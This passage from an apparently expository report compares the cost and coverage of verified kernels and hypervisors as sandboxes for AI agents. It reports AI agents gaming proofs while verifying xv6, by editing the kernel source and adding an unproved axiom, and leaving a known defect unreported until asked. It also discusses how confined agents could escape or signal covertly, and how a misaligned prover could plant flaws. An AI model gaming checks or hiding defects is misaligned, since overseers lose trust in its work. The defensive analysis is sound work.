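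*The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes how AWS deals with timing channels by never letting customers' virtual machines share a level 1 or level 2 cache or run threads on the same CPU complex. This follows the first half of the principle behind time protection in seL4, which is to give each domain its own hardware. It should block most of the channels that Ge and colleagues measured, but it would not stop two cooperating agents from signalling through hardware that all the cores use, such as the connection to main memory.

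### Checking the proof from outside

According to Amazon Science, Isabelle could check the engine's proof, then about a quarter of a million lines long, in half an hour on an ordinary laptop. Anyone with the files could therefore quickly confirm that the theorems follow from the definitions, then spend their time examining the definitions, where a specification gap would be.

As of June 2026, however, AWS had not yet let third parties inspect the source code and proofs, though it planned to. It had published AutoCorrode, the general library for reasoning about μRust, so outsiders could study the method. Participants in a 2026 tutorial at PLDI, a programming languages conference, worked through two hours of exercises, including examples from the engine. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the Nitro System's design in 2023, before AWS launched the engine.

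For now, customers mostly have to trust AWS's account of what the theorems mean. They have reasons to: the researchers who put their names to the work include Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, and a false claim would be embarrassing once inspectors saw the files. But the engine has not yet had the kind of scrutiny that seL4 has had. seL4's code and proofs are public, and outsiders have used them to find faults in its assumptions.

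A company that runs AI agents can nevertheless use the engine far more easily than seL4. It can rent a Graviton5 virtual machine and install Linux as usual. To benefit from the proofs, it needs a separate virtual machine for each agent, because programs inside the same virtual machine are separated only by its Linux kernel, not by the engine.

Nitro also relies less than SeKVM on a large host system to control the network. Wilson explains that separate hardware, the Nitro Cards, handles networking and storage. An agent that took over the unproved part of the hypervisor would still have to get past these cards to gain new network access. AWS reports no proofs for the cards' software.

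By December 2026 the Nitro Isolation Engine had been on general sale for about six months. A public cloud faces more attackers than the HACMS helicopter in Arizona did, and faces them every day, so a long record without an escape would eventually be some evidence that the engine is secure. But that record would be harder to interpret than the HACMS trial. DARPA knew who was attacking, what access they had and how long they spent, and the red team had a strong incentive to report any success. Nobody knows how many skilled attackers have tried to break the engine, and one who succeeded might not disclose it.

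## What verification and its upkeep have cost

seL4 still has the fullest public accounts of any verified kernel. Klein and colleagues published the first figures in 2009, and by 2014 they could add the security proofs and a cost per line. They counted effort in person-years, each of which is one person's full-time work for a year.

### The bill for seL4

For the seL4 kernel itself, the Haskell prototype took about two person-years and the 8,700 lines of C took two person-months. An experienced team in Karlsruhe had needed about six person-years for Pistachio, an earlier microkernel of the same family, and a standard estimating tool predicts four for a program of seL4's size. Writing the kernel twice, first in Haskell and then in C, therefore seems to have saved time.

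The seL4 proof took about nine times as much effort as the kernel itself and came to 200,000 lines of Isabelle. The table follows the breakdown that Klein and colleagues gave in 2014.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Prototype and C code | 2.2 |
| General tools and proof libraries | 9 |
| Formal specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof from abstract to executable specification | 8 |
| Proof from executable specification to C | 3 |
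| **Verified kernel, subtotal** | **22.7** |
| Fast path for short messages | 0.4 |
| Integrity and confidentiality | 4.1 |
| Check of the machine code | 2 |
| capDL model and its proof | 2 |
| **Total** | **31.2** |

The team counted hours week by week for the fast path, the security proofs and capDL. The other figures are rough estimates, which the team describes as conservative.

Refinement greatly reduced the effort needed for the security proofs. The integrity proof took 7.4 person-months, about a tenth of the estimated effort for a direct proof about the C code. The confidentiality proof took 40.7 person-months, nearly half of which went into removing nondeterminism from the specification and repairing the older proofs that this broke.

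Klein and colleagues estimated that a team using the same methods on a new kernel would need 8 person-years, 6 of them for the proof. Most of the saving would come from reusing the tools. Nobody has tested this estimate directly, but later teams verified smaller kernels with less effort.

The 22.7 person-years of work cost $362 per line of code. Repeating it would take 8 person-years and cost $127 per line. These figures imply about $139,000 per person-year. The security proofs added $78 per line.

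The usual comparison is with the Common Criteria, an international scheme that certifies product security at levels from 1 to 7. An industry rule of thumb puts the cost of level 6 at $1,000 per line of code. The 2009 paper on seL4 gives a figure ten times higher, which its authors later called "an embarrassing typo". Even level 7 does not require a formal link between the design and the code, so seL4's proof offers more assurance than either level, for roughly a third of the cost of level 6.

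That comparison somewhat favors seL4. In *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post on his blog microkerneldude, Heiser cites a similar estimate from Green Hills, which sells a high-assurance microkernel. The Green Hills figure includes outside evaluation and certification, which seL4's omits. But seL4's $362 a line includes nine person-years of work on general tools, although Heiser describes the cost as excluding them. Without them, the figure would be about $220 a line. He estimates that well-engineered kernels with no proof cost a half to a third as much as seL4.

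At the same rate, all 31.2 person-years would cost about $4.3 million. Anthropic's thousand runs against OpenBSD cost less than $20,000, so attacking is far cheaper than proving. But a proof costs the same however skilled the attacker is, while a defender who relies on finding bugs has to search at least as well as every attacker.

### Five projects side by side

The proof-to-code ratio is lines of proof divided by lines of verified code. A dash in the table marks a figure missing from this comparison.

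| | Code (lines) | Proof (lines) | Ratio | Effort (person-years) | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | 8,700 | 200,000 | 23 | 20.5 for the proof, 2.2 for the kernel | Low; people wrote nearly all of it in Isabelle |
| CertiKOS | 6,500 | about 95,000 | 15 | about 4 in all | Low to moderate; written in Coq, in layers that simplify each step |
| SeKVM's core | 3,800 | 32,700 | 9 | 2 for the proof, 1 for changing KVM | Low; people wrote the layer proofs in Coq |
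| Nitro Isolation Engine, 2026 | – | about 330,000 | – | – | Moderate; Isabelle with custom automation |
| Rust kernels (Atmosphere, CortenMM) | – | – | – | – | High; a solver guided by annotations |

The CertiKOS figures come from *Building Certified Concurrent OS Kernels* (Gu, Shao and colleagues, 2019). The team spent about two person-years on the original single-core kernel and two more on concurrency and other features. The 95,000 lines of specification and proof consist of 5,249 lines of specifications, about 40,000 of definitions and lemmas, and 50,000 of proof scripts for the new concurrency features. That total may omit some proofs for the older kernel. Li and colleagues, who built SeKVM, put the effort for CertiKOS at three person-years rather than four.

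Neither Amazon Science nor Chong and colleagues say how many lines of Rust the Nitro Isolation Engine has or how long its proofs took. Amazon Science calls the proof comparable in scale to seL4's. The two are comparable in length, but judging how efficient the work was would also require the engine's code size. The proof is unfinished, so it will get longer.

Atmosphere, a verified kernel, and CortenMM, a verified memory manager, are both recent and appear in *KVerus* (2026), a paper on generating proofs for Rust code. This work uses the verification tool Verus, with which there is little experience so far. According to *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026), a collection of nearly all the open-source systems verified with Verus contains only eight, with under 200,000 lines in total.

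### Why the ratios don't compare

The table's ratios of proof to code depend heavily on what people count, so they are weak evidence that SeKVM's method is more than twice as efficient as seL4's. The 200,000 lines for seL4 include general libraries and proofs that a program generated. The two refinement proofs alone come to 165,000 lines, which gives a ratio of 19. Dividing the full 200,000 by the 7,500 lines of C that the proof covers gives 27. SeKVM's 32,700 lines include 6,000 of layer specifications and 1,800 that model the machine. Leaving those out reduces its ratio from 9 to under 7.

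The tools differ even more in how much of the proof a person has to write. In Isabelle or Coq, a person writes the proof as a script. In Verus, as with the Pancake driver, the programmer annotates the code and an automatic solver searches for the proof. For the five-line copying function, a Verus programmer might write only the specification and the loop invariant, and the solver would handle the arithmetic, which adds no lines to the count. A low ratio in Verus therefore partly reflects the solver's work.

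The projects also proved different theorems. SeKVM's proof includes confidentiality and integrity, while seL4's 200,000 lines of proof cover only functional correctness. CertiKOS's proof, unlike seL4's, covers several cores running at once. Rust's compiler rules out many memory errors before verification begins, so a proof about Rust code can be shorter and still establish as much.

Effort per thousand lines of code is a somewhat better measure. It was about 1.3 person-years for seL4's proof, excluding work on general tools, 0.6 for CertiKOS and 0.5 for SeKVM's proof. The later teams were probably more efficient, and they had better tools and seL4's example to learn from. Their kernels were also smaller, which may explain part of the difference.

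The amount people must read is more useful than either measure for deciding how far to trust a proof. In CertiKOS, they must read the 450 lines that specify the system calls and the 943 that describe the hardware, because a mistake in either could make the theorem worthless. They don't need to read the other 90,000 or so lines, because a mistake there would make the proof fail.

### How the work grows with size

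Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, looked for a way to predict the length of a proof. They analysed 15,018 lemmas, the intermediate results from which larger proofs are built, in about 215,000 lines of Isabelle. The lemmas came from seL4 and two other large verification projects. Proof length grew consistently with the square of the size of the statement. If *s* is the size of the statement and *a* a constant, then roughly:

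proof length = *a* × *s*²

Doubling the size of a statement makes its proof four times as long. The group had previously found that effort grows in proportion to proof length, so effort should also quadruple.

The rule applies to individual lemmas, not to whole systems. If a program doubles in size but consists of twice as many independent parts, each with statements as small as before, the proof only doubles. The same formula shows why verifiers try to break a problem up. Splitting one statement of size *s* into *k* equal parts gives a total length of

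*k* × *a* × (*s*/*k*)² = *a* × *s*²/*k*

Dividing the kernel into ten parts makes the proof a tenth as long, plus whatever it takes to show that the parts fit together. CertiKOS is divided into layers to try to shorten the proof in this way.

Kernels are hard to split this way because their parts share so much data. In the first stage of seL4's proof, 80% of the effort went into invariants, which every operation has to preserve. Heiser writes that, in his experience, the effort for a whole system grows roughly with the square of its size. This is a rule of thumb, but larger attempts have been consistent with it. In the late 1970s, a team at UCLA spent five person-years on a secure version of Unix and completed 90% of the specification but only 20% of the proofs. According to Gu and colleagues, Microsoft's Hyper-V project verified about 20% of the code and proved less about it than full functional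 correctness.

A better programming language can reduce the effort of verification. Heiser's group designed Cogent, a language whose compiler produces C code together with a proof that the C is correct. The group wrote a file system, BilbyFS, in Cogent and verified two of its functions. This needed 500 lines of Cogent and 7,500 lines of proof, and took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4 by Heiser's count. BilbyFS was about as fast as file systems written in C but used roughly twice as much processor time. Heiser warned against drawing strong conclusions from such small pieces of code.

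### What changes cost

A proof applies to one version of a program. After every change to seL4, a proof checker rechecks all the proofs and reports which parts no longer hold, and somebody has to repair them. Klein and colleagues recorded several cases, with all times given for one person.

| Change | Writing the code | Repairing the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimization | About a day | 2–3 days |
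| System call that combines several existing ones | A day | Under a week |
| Fast path for short messages | – | 5 months |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several months | 1.5–2 years |
| Reply capabilities | – | About a year |

The number of changed lines is a poor guide to how much proof effort a change requires. Reply capabilities let a program answer a message without holding a permanent right to contact the sender. Adding them changed less than 5% of the code but took 17% as much effort as the original proof. The kernel had previously created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions. Now it had to do so while passing messages, so many facts that other proofs relied on were no longer true. By contrast, the team could quickly repair the proof after adding a system call that interacted with little else.

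Developers normally spend a lot of time fixing implementation bugs after release. Klein and colleagues report that verification removes this work for the code it covers. Developers still have to fix bugs in the unproved parts, as the 2026 releases show. Proofs can also simplify changes to the code. In one case, the team used a known invariant to reduce an optimization from about 20 lines to one.

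Supporting a new processor takes a lot of work for a different reason. Much of the specification stays the same, but everything about the hardware has to be proved again. Proofcraft gives no person-years for its 64-bit Arm proofs, and its staff were doing other work at the same time. Still, anyone who chose that processor in April 2024 because of the functional correctness proof had to wait more than two years for the confidentiality proof.

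The wait for MCS, the configuration that limits each program's processor time, was longer. Proofcraft describes the first MCS proof as "years in the making". During those years, users had to choose between the feature and the proof. MCS changes the kernel and its interface in many places, so it is closer to the high-effort changes in the table than to the low-effort ones. Proofcraft delivered a smaller change, the new runtime schedules for domains, together with its proof.

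A company that runs AI agents and needs a new feature or a quick fix in verified code can either wait for the proof to be updated or run a kernel that the existing proof no longer covers. Most companies would probably run the unverified kernel when customers are waiting.

### Who pays

Governments pay for much of this work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the 64-bit Arm security proofs. DARPA funded the helicopter trials and is paying to bring the MCS proof to Arm. Germany's Cyberagentur, a state agency for cybersecurity research, funds Proofcraft's work on the static multikernel. AWS paid for its own proofs, which cover only its own engine.

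What gets verified depends partly on the needs of a few security agencies, which build vehicles and communications equipment more often than AI servers. This may help explain why nobody has a project to verify seL4's IOMMU support.

Some of the missing proofs look affordable. The original integrity and confidentiality proofs took 4.1 person-years, or about $570,000 at the implied rate. About a third of that effort went into making the specification deterministic, and a team working on x64 should be able to reuse much of that work. Security proofs for x64 might therefore cost less than the originals, but they would cover only a single-core kernel without virtual machines. A company that wanted multicore support and virtual machines would need to pay for much harder proofs, and to keep paying for as long as it kept changing the kernel.

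### Sixteen billion dollars for Linux

In a 2026 forum discussion about whether the world could make its software unhackable, one participant estimated the cost of rewriting Linux to seL4's standard:

40,000,000 lines × $400 per line = $16,000,000,000

The participant called this an "extremely naive linear extrapolation". Verification would take about 115,000 person-years at seL4's implied rate. At the estimated repeat cost of $127 a line, it would cost about $5 billion, which several technology companies could afford.

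The linear sum assumes that the 40-millionth line costs no more to verify than the first. Linux, by this count, is about 4,600 times the size of seL4. If effort grew with the square of size, the cost would be 4,600 times the linear estimate:

$16 billion × 4,600 ≈ $74 trillion

This figure isn't a reliable forecast either. It comes from extending a rule of thumb for systems of about ten thousand lines to one of 40 million, and a team that spent so much would divide the work. Much of Linux consists of largely unrelated drivers, and any one machine uses only a few of them. But they all run with full privilege in the same memory, so the verifier must prove that no driver corrupts data belonging to other code. The true cost of proving Linux would probably be between the two sums, and I doubt it would be near the lower one.

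The sum also leaves out three difficulties. No one has a specification of Linux to prove it against. Linux runs on many cores at once, which seL4's proofs do not yet cover. Linux developers change the code constantly, and each change could break proofs about other parts of the kernel.

Another participant in the discussion doubted that most people would want a verified Linux, because a correct implementation would still have the weaknesses of Linux's security model. That participant thought finishing seL4's network software and drivers would be more useful. Others expected AI to bring such figures down, and all the figures given here come from proofs that people wrote mostly by hand.

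For a sandbox, the cost of a small verified layer beneath unverified software may be more relevant. Li and colleagues needed one person-year to reorganize KVM, changing about 1,500 lines of its code, and two more to verify the new core. At seL4's implied rate, three person-years would cost about $420,000, or $110 per line of the core. Spread over the more than 2 million lines above the core, it is about 20 cents per line.

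Upkeep should take less work too. The theorem holds whatever the software above the core does, so developers can update Linux's drivers and file systems without repairing a proof, as long as the core stays the same. The machine does run slightly slower. Basic operations such as a call to the hypervisor took 17 to 28% longer than in ordinary KVM, though most real applications ran within 10% of their speed without any hypervisor.

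SeKVM took little work to verify, but its proof guarantees less than a proof of Linux would, because an agent that took over SeKVM's host would still have the host's network connection. To rule this out by proof, a company would also have to verify the code that controls the network card, and the amount of work would depend mainly on how small it could make that code.

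## Kernel proofs written with AI agents

AI agents have since produced a kernel proof for far less money. In September 2026 Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich of MIT reported that agents running Anthropic's Claude Code had verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel for teaching operating systems, in 102 days. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, which they revised in October, describes the proof and how the agents behaved while writing it.

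### The kernel and the theorem

xv6 has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, fewer than seL4, but it does more inside the kernel. It runs on several cores at once, includes a disk driver and a file system that survives power cuts, and can interrupt its own kernel code to switch processes. seL4 leaves file systems and drivers to ordinary programs, and its proofs cover one core. Nobody designed xv6 for verification. Apart from fixing bugs and making a few small changes, such as removing a debugging feature that ignored locks, the researchers proved the code as it was.

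Compiling xv6 produces a kernel of 8,725 machine instructions and a disk image that holds the first user programs. The theorem is about the exact bytes of both. It covers every run of a modelled eight-core RISC-V computer that starts with this disk image and loads this kernel at each boot. In all these runs, the kernel's invariants hold and the console output follows stated rules. For example, if a user types `echo hello world`, the machine can print only `hello world` or one of the listed error messages. The rules also cover pipes between programs and files that persist after a restart.

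The theorem also covers programs that nobody has verified, which matters more for AI agents. The proof shows that every instruction a program could run without kernel privilege either leaves the kernel's state intact or passes control to the kernel's handler, so by induction a program can run forever without damaging the kernel. The researchers added a simple sandbox that blocks six system calls, including those for opening files, deleting them and killing other processes. A sandboxed program can print anything until the next restart, even a fake command prompt, but it can change a file only if it inherited access to it.

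### Reasoning about one core at a time

Even two overlapping kernel calls can interleave in a great many ways. In the xv6 model, eight cores and several devices run at once, and a single instruction consists of many steps. Concurrent separation logic handles this by tracking the ownership of each piece of memory.

The statement *a* ↦ *v* means that address *a* holds the value *v* and that only code whose proof has this statement may use *a*. The symbol ∗ joins statements about separate pieces of memory. Two proofs can therefore never both have *a* ↦ *v*.

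Suppose a shared counter holds 5 and two cores each add 1. Each core loads the number, adds 1 and stores the result. If both load 5 before either stores, the counter ends at 6 instead of 7. The kernel prevents this with a lock, a memory word *L* that holds 0 when the lock is free and 1 when a core has taken it. The verifier attaches an invariant to the lock, which must be true at every instant:

∃*v*. *L* ↦ *v* ∗ ((*v* = 0 ∗ ∃*n*. count ↦ *n*) ∨ *v* = 1)

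While the lock is free, the invariant holds the statement count ↦ *n*, which represents ownership of the counter. A core takes the lock with one indivisible instruction that writes 1 and returns the old value. If the old value was 0, that core's proof receives the statement. No other core's proof can then have it, so the verifier can check the load, the addition and the store as if the machine had a single core. To release the lock, the core's proof must return the statement to the invariant. Code that used the counter without the lock would fail verification at the first access.

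A general theorem then combines the proofs for all the cores into one result that covers every possible order of steps. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's framework, MachCSL, treats devices and the translation hardware the same way. The disk driver gives up ownership of a buffer while the disk controller uses it. The kernel's shared page table belongs to an invariant, because any core's translation hardware may read it at any moment. Even a momentarily wrong entry, like the one in the SeKVM example, would break the proof.

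### What people did, and the cost

The researchers designed the framework and worked closely on the abstractions and invariants. They typed 6,058 prompts, which together were about three times as long as their paper. Half of the prompts were 13 words or shorter. The agents wrote the proofs and most of the intermediate specifications, with up to eight sessions running at once.

Once a function had a clear specification, the agents were good at proving it correct, but they were poor at finding the right abstractions. Their first file system proofs reasoned about the raw contents of disk blocks and became unmanageable, until the researchers made them introduce files and directories as abstractions. In another case, an agent spent about two days revising a flawed plan. Two other agents then reviewed the plan in about ten rounds over a few hours, after which the first agent finished the proof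 in two hours. The xv6 proof still needed specialists to guide the agents, as Kleppmann (2025) had said of such proofs in *Prediction*, where he also wrote that the process could become fully automatic within a few years.

The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of xv6, roughly ten times seL4's ratio. This total includes 331,166 tool-generated lines, as well as proofs about RISC-V and user programs. About 725,000 lines deal with the kernel itself, or 109 for each line of xv6. The proof is long partly because it works at the level of machine instructions. The agents also spelled out many steps, instead of using general automation, to make checking faster. A 24-core machine can check the whole proof in 81 minutes.

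The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, or about 45 cents per line of xv6, compared with $362 per line for seL4. This excludes the cost of rented computers and the researchers' time. If both researchers worked full time for all 102 days, they spent about 0.56 person-years. At seL4's implied cost per person-year, their time adds $78,000 and brings the cost to about $12 per line, a thirtieth of seL4's. Both had years of experience with verified file systems, so another team might need longer.

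Keeping the proofs up to date also took little work. Recompiling a kernel moves its addresses, which breaks proofs about its machine code throughout. The researchers updated xv6 26 times. The typical update took an agent 35 minutes and two prompts, and the longest took 12.2 hours. Most of the changes were small, so these figures don't show how agents would handle a change like adding reply capabilities to seL4, which took about a year of proof repair.

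### Bugs in the kernel and in the hardware model

The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in the search program `grep`. Some let an ordinary program crash the kernel, for instance by creating so many links to one file that a counter overflowed. Another affected isolation. When xv6 loaded a program into memory that another program had used, it didn't clear the instruction cache, so the processor could run leftover instructions from the earlier program. seL4's proofs would not catch a bug like this.

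One bug was in the official RISC-V model, which is written in the Sail language. Processors record in each page table entry whether a program has used the page. The model wrote this record back without checking that the entry was still valid, so one core could restore an entry that another core had just deleted. The model's developers agreed this was an error. The researchers also found a bug in the tool that translates the model into Lean. In a condition of the form "A and B", the Lean version evaluated B even when A was false, which could change the state of the modelled processor.

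### Which of seL4's assumptions disappear

| Assumed for seL4 | In the xv6 proof |
|---|---|
| Boot code is correct | Proved from the first instruction |
| Assembly code is correct | Proved |
| The compiler is correct (for builds without a machine-code proof) | Unnecessary, since the theorem concerns the compiled kernel |
| The kernel manages caches and the TLB correctly | Proved for the TLB and instruction cache in the model |
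| The kernel's own reads and writes go where the model puts them | Proved, with address translation in the model |
| DMA devices are absent or behave well | Proved for one modelled disk controller |
| The hardware behaves as the model predicts | Still assumed |
| The proof checker is sound | Still assumed |

The proof covers DMA only within the model, so a real disk controller with faulty or hostile firmware could still write anywhere in memory. To check the model, Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests on an emulator, a RISC-V board and a simulated processor, and found 35 discrepancies. Most were minor, but one required changes to the proof because the modelled disk handled requests strictly in order and the emulated one did not. Another discrepancy remains. The model's TLB has exactly 64 entries in a fixed arrangement, and the emulator kept a translation that the model would have discarded.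 The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to processors whose TLBs work differently.

The proof also omits several properties that matter for a sandbox:

- **Noninterference.** No theorem prevents one program from learning another's secrets. A strict version would probably be false, because all programs draw memory from one pool. A program that asks for memory until the kernel refuses learns something about how much the others are using, and two sandboxed programs could signal in this way. seL4 avoids the problem by making each program supply the memory for its own kernel objects.
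- **Timing.** The theorem puts no limit on what a program can learn from how long operations take.
- **Liveness.** A kernel that stopped before printing anything would satisfy the theorem. The researchers ran xv6 to confirm that it does respond. It still halts deliberately if it runs out of certain internal records, whereas seL4's proof rules out such halts.
- **Weaker memory models.** The model lets a core read somewhat stale data but assumes that all cores agree on the order of writes. The RISC-V standard permits processors that reorder more than this.

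### A teaching kernel

xv6 cannot replace the kernels that AI companies use. The verified system has drivers for a serial console and a simple disk, but not for networks or GPUs. Its processor model leaves out floating-point arithmetic and hypervisor support, so it could not host the Linux guest that most agents' tools need. By the count used earlier, Linux is about 6,000 times as large as xv6, and much of its code exists for speed or for unusual hardware, which a teaching kernel can ignore.

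The method may be more useful than the kernel, because it could be applied to other unproved code. seL4's boot code, for example, is unproved and has about 1,200 lines, well within the range the agents handled here. The code that manages IOMMUs is another candidate, though someone would first have to write a model of an IOMMU.

### Other AI-written proofs in 2026

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), co-authored by Zeldovich, presents the work on 123 open-source libraries mentioned earlier. Claude worked with a company called Theorem to prove security properties of the compiled code. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the total at 180 million lines, or about 750,000 for each of the 239 entry points. Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) puts it at a billion. On either count, proof length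 is no longer a useful measure of human effort.

Most of these libraries run as parts of ordinary programs, and so does the code covered by a proof from the security firm Zellic and its partner V12. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about everything a Linux process does while running one x86 program, including the standard C library. This is progress on x86, which many servers use, but the proof does not cover the Linux kernel beneath the program.

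*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) extends the use of AI agents to hardware. In five weeks, Hickey directed agents that produced an application, a verified compiler, a small executive to run programs, and the design of a RISC-V processor, which he sent for manufacture. No person reviewed the proofs or wrote any of the circuit design.

Time savings are harder to establish, because they depend on a guess about how long the work would have taken without AI. According to a presentation by the makers of Lean, Ilya Sergey verified a safety checker for the Move programming language in 27 working days instead of an estimated five to six months. Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, spent four person-weeks in 2025 on a proof about transaction fees and thinks agents could now cut that to less than one.

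In most of this work, people still decided what to prove. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) tried leaving that to the agents too. The agents studied three codebases, wrote the specifications, proved more than 1,200 theorems, and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. The system is therefore good at finding bugs, but each theorem shows only that the code matches what an AI thought it should do, which is weak grounds for relying on the code to confine another AI.

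### Can an AI write the proofs that confine AI?

Because AI agents can write proofs so cheaply, a company might use one model to verify a kernel and then run copies of that model in sandboxes on top of it. A misaligned model would have a reason to leave a flaw that lets its copies escape.

A checker examines the proof whoever wrote it, so a dishonest author would have to change something other than the proof, such as the code or the axioms. The xv6 agents did this twice, without any sign of ill intent. They had to prove that no other process can interfere when xv6 picks a free record for a new file, which was false because of a bug nobody had yet noticed. On one attempt, an agent changed the kernel's source code so that the proof would succeed. The researchers caught this because the agent couldn't alter the official copy of xv6. On another attempt, an agent added the statement it needed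 as an axiom, which the researchers caught because an automatic report listed every axiom behind the main theorem.

A third problem was in the theorem about power cuts. The theorem assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it proved nothing about whether data survived. A proof checker could not have caught this, because each step of the proof was valid. An agent had recorded the defect in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether all the projects were finished and ready to archive.

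For the main xv6 theorem, people have to read 4,627 lines of definitions, plus about 21,000 lines of the official processor model. The 4,627 lines are a small fraction of the 1.6 million lines of proof, but they are 70% as long as the kernel, and one wrong line could undermine the guarantee. For example, if an author left one kind of DMA request out of the disk model, the theorem could be true of the model but not of a real disk. The conformance tests would reveal the omission only if one of them used that kind of request. People must also trust the short program that copies the compiled kernel into the proof, since a dishonest version could copy a different kernel.

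The proof checker can also have flaws. In 2026, AI agents found vulnerabilities in Lean's core, which its defenders had argued had no known holes. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, describes the response: Lean now comes with four additional checkers, and one command runs a finished proof through all of them. Under close human supervision, Claude wrote one of the new checkers and a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction. The official checker verified that proof, so a flaw in the official checker could in principle hide a flaw in the new one.

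Kaashoek and Zeldovich later had an agent translate their whole development from Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, into Lean. Two unrelated proof checkers have now accepted versions of the result. Someone still has to confirm that the two theorems mean the same thing, and both versions rely on the same processor model.

AI can help people examine a specification. Category Labs asked Claude Opus 4.8 to review a C++ function that contained a known bug, and it missed the bug in repeated trials. It found the bug when it was given a formal specification of the function and told to look for a counterexample. The company also reports that agents sometimes spend days trying to prove a false statement, then refute it immediately when asked to. A cautious company could have one model write the proofs and a different one look for errors in the definitions, although this would help little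 if the two models shared bad aims.

The danger is greater if an AI writes the code too. People wrote xv6, so a dishonest agent would have had to rely on an existing flaw. In a project like Hickey's, an AI could build a flaw into anything the theorems don't cover. For example, a kernel could be written to leak one program's secrets to another through timing and still be fully verified under a theorem like xv6's.

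AI-written proofs for seL4's missing features would carry less of this risk. People wrote the kernel and published its integrity and confidentiality theorems years before AI could have influenced them. An agent would be proving familiar statements about existing code, and reviewers could focus on whatever it added to the hardware model.

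## Memory-safe languages as a cheaper partial answer

A proof of functional correctness needs a specification that people have to read closely, whoever writes the proof. A memory-safe language excludes one class of errors from every program without a specification. This class includes buffer overflows and the use of memory after the program has released it. Some languages do this with extra software that manages memory while the program runs. Rust, the language of the Nitro Isolation Engine, does most of the checking in the compiler, so it suits kernels and hypervisors better.

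### Ownership and borrowing

Three rules do most of the work:

- Every value has one owner, which is a variable. When the owner goes out of use, the program releases the value's memory. If the programmer passes ownership to another variable, the compiler rejects any later use of the first one.
- Other code can borrow the value through a reference. At any moment there may be many references that only read the value or one that can change it, but never both.
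- No reference may outlast the value it refers to.

The last rule prevents leftover references to released memory, which seL4's verifiers had to exclude with invariants about capabilities. The second rule prevents data races, in which one thread changes a value while another is using it. In the example of two cores adding to a shared counter, a Rust programmer would put the counter inside a lock, and code that tried to use the counter without taking the lock wouldn't compile.

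Array positions often depend on input, so Rust checks them while the program runs. The five-line copying function would look like this:

```rust
fn copy_in(buf: &mut [u8; 64], src: &[u8]) {
    for i in 0..src.len() {
        buf[i] = src[i];
    }
}
```

The reference `src` includes its length. The compiler accepts the function even though it is missing the same check as the C version. When an application supplies 65 bytes, the program panics (stops with an error) at `buf[64]` and leaves the next byte in memory unchanged. The application can no longer change its own permissions, but it may still be able to crash the kernel. The specification required the function to return without changing anything in this case, so both versions would have failed seL4's proof.

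### Why kernels need unsafe code

Rust lets programmers mark a block of code as `unsafe` and, inside it, do a few things the compiler cannot check, such as using a plain number as a memory address. A kernel has to do this to operate devices, switch page tables or read an application's memory. In a real system call, `src` would arrive as two numbers, an address and a length. Some unsafe code would have to turn them into a reference, and the compiler could not check that the length was right. If it was wrong, the safe loop above could read memory that belongs to someone else.

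*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), an account by a Google engineer, reports that about 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks. Most of Rust's checks still apply inside them, and programmers usually wrap each block in a small function that is safe to call. Even so, Lean's developers attribute about two thirds of vulnerabilities in Rust software generally to unsafe code. They add that programmers normally state the conditions for using such code safely only in comments, which no tool checks.

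### A memory-safe program that grants the wrong page

Suppose a hypervisor written in Rust gives each virtual machine a continuous range of physical pages. Machine A has pages 100 to 199 and machine B has pages 200 to 299. The hypervisor records the first page of each range and the first page after it, so A's record contains 100 and 200. A guest can ask the hypervisor to make physical page `p` available as its own page `g`:

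```rust
struct Vm { first: usize, end: usize, table: [u64; 512] }

fn map_page(vm: &mut Vm, g: usize, p: usize) -> bool {
    if g >= 512 || p < vm.first || p > vm.end {
        return false;
    }
    vm.table[g] = (p as u64) * 4096 + READ_WRITE;
    true
}
```

Machine A requests page 200. Because 200 is neither less than 100 nor greater than 200, the function accepts the request and writes the address 819,200 into A's page table, with permission to read and write. A can now read and change the first page of B's memory. The test should have been `p >= vm.end`.

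This code passes Rust's checks. The function holds the only reference that can change `vm`, the index `g` is within the table's bounds, and the value written there is an ordinary 64-bit number. Rust's checks don't cover the processor's later use of that number to grant access. The forbidden access also happens outside the Rust program, when the guest runs and the processor translates its addresses.

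A specification would require every entry in A's table to point to a page in A's range. The verifier would then have to prove:

*p* ≤ end implies *p* < end

This is false when *p* equals end, so the proof fails at the faulty test. The test is off by one, like the mistake in `copy_in`. Rust catches this kind of mistake when it involves an array in the program's own memory, but not a page that the program hands out.

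*Verifying Rust Implementation of Page Tables in a Software Enclave Hypervisor* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives this kind of error as the reason for verifying HyperEnclave, a Rust hypervisor that the Chinese company Ant Group uses in its cloud services. The paper distinguishes mistakes in the design, where the intended page tables would not isolate programs, from mistakes in implementing it. A memory-safe language prevents neither kind, and the mistake in `map_page` is one of implementation.

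### How many vulnerabilities are memory errors?

Vander Stoep uses 70% as the industry's usual figure for the share of vulnerabilities that come from memory errors. Android's share was above 70% from 2019 to 2021, has been below it since, and fell under 20% for the first time in 2025. The share is calculated from all vulnerabilities in Android's own and third-party code in five languages, and the 2025 data does not yet include the last two months of the year.

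A share can fall just because other vulnerabilities become more common, but here the absolute number fell too. The Hacker News (2025) gives 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and fewer than 50 by 2024. This happened while Android's total amount of memory-unsafe code was still growing. Google (2024) explains that vulnerabilities are mostly in new or recently changed code and that their number decays exponentially as the code ages. If the average lifetime is λ, the fraction that remains after time *t* is:

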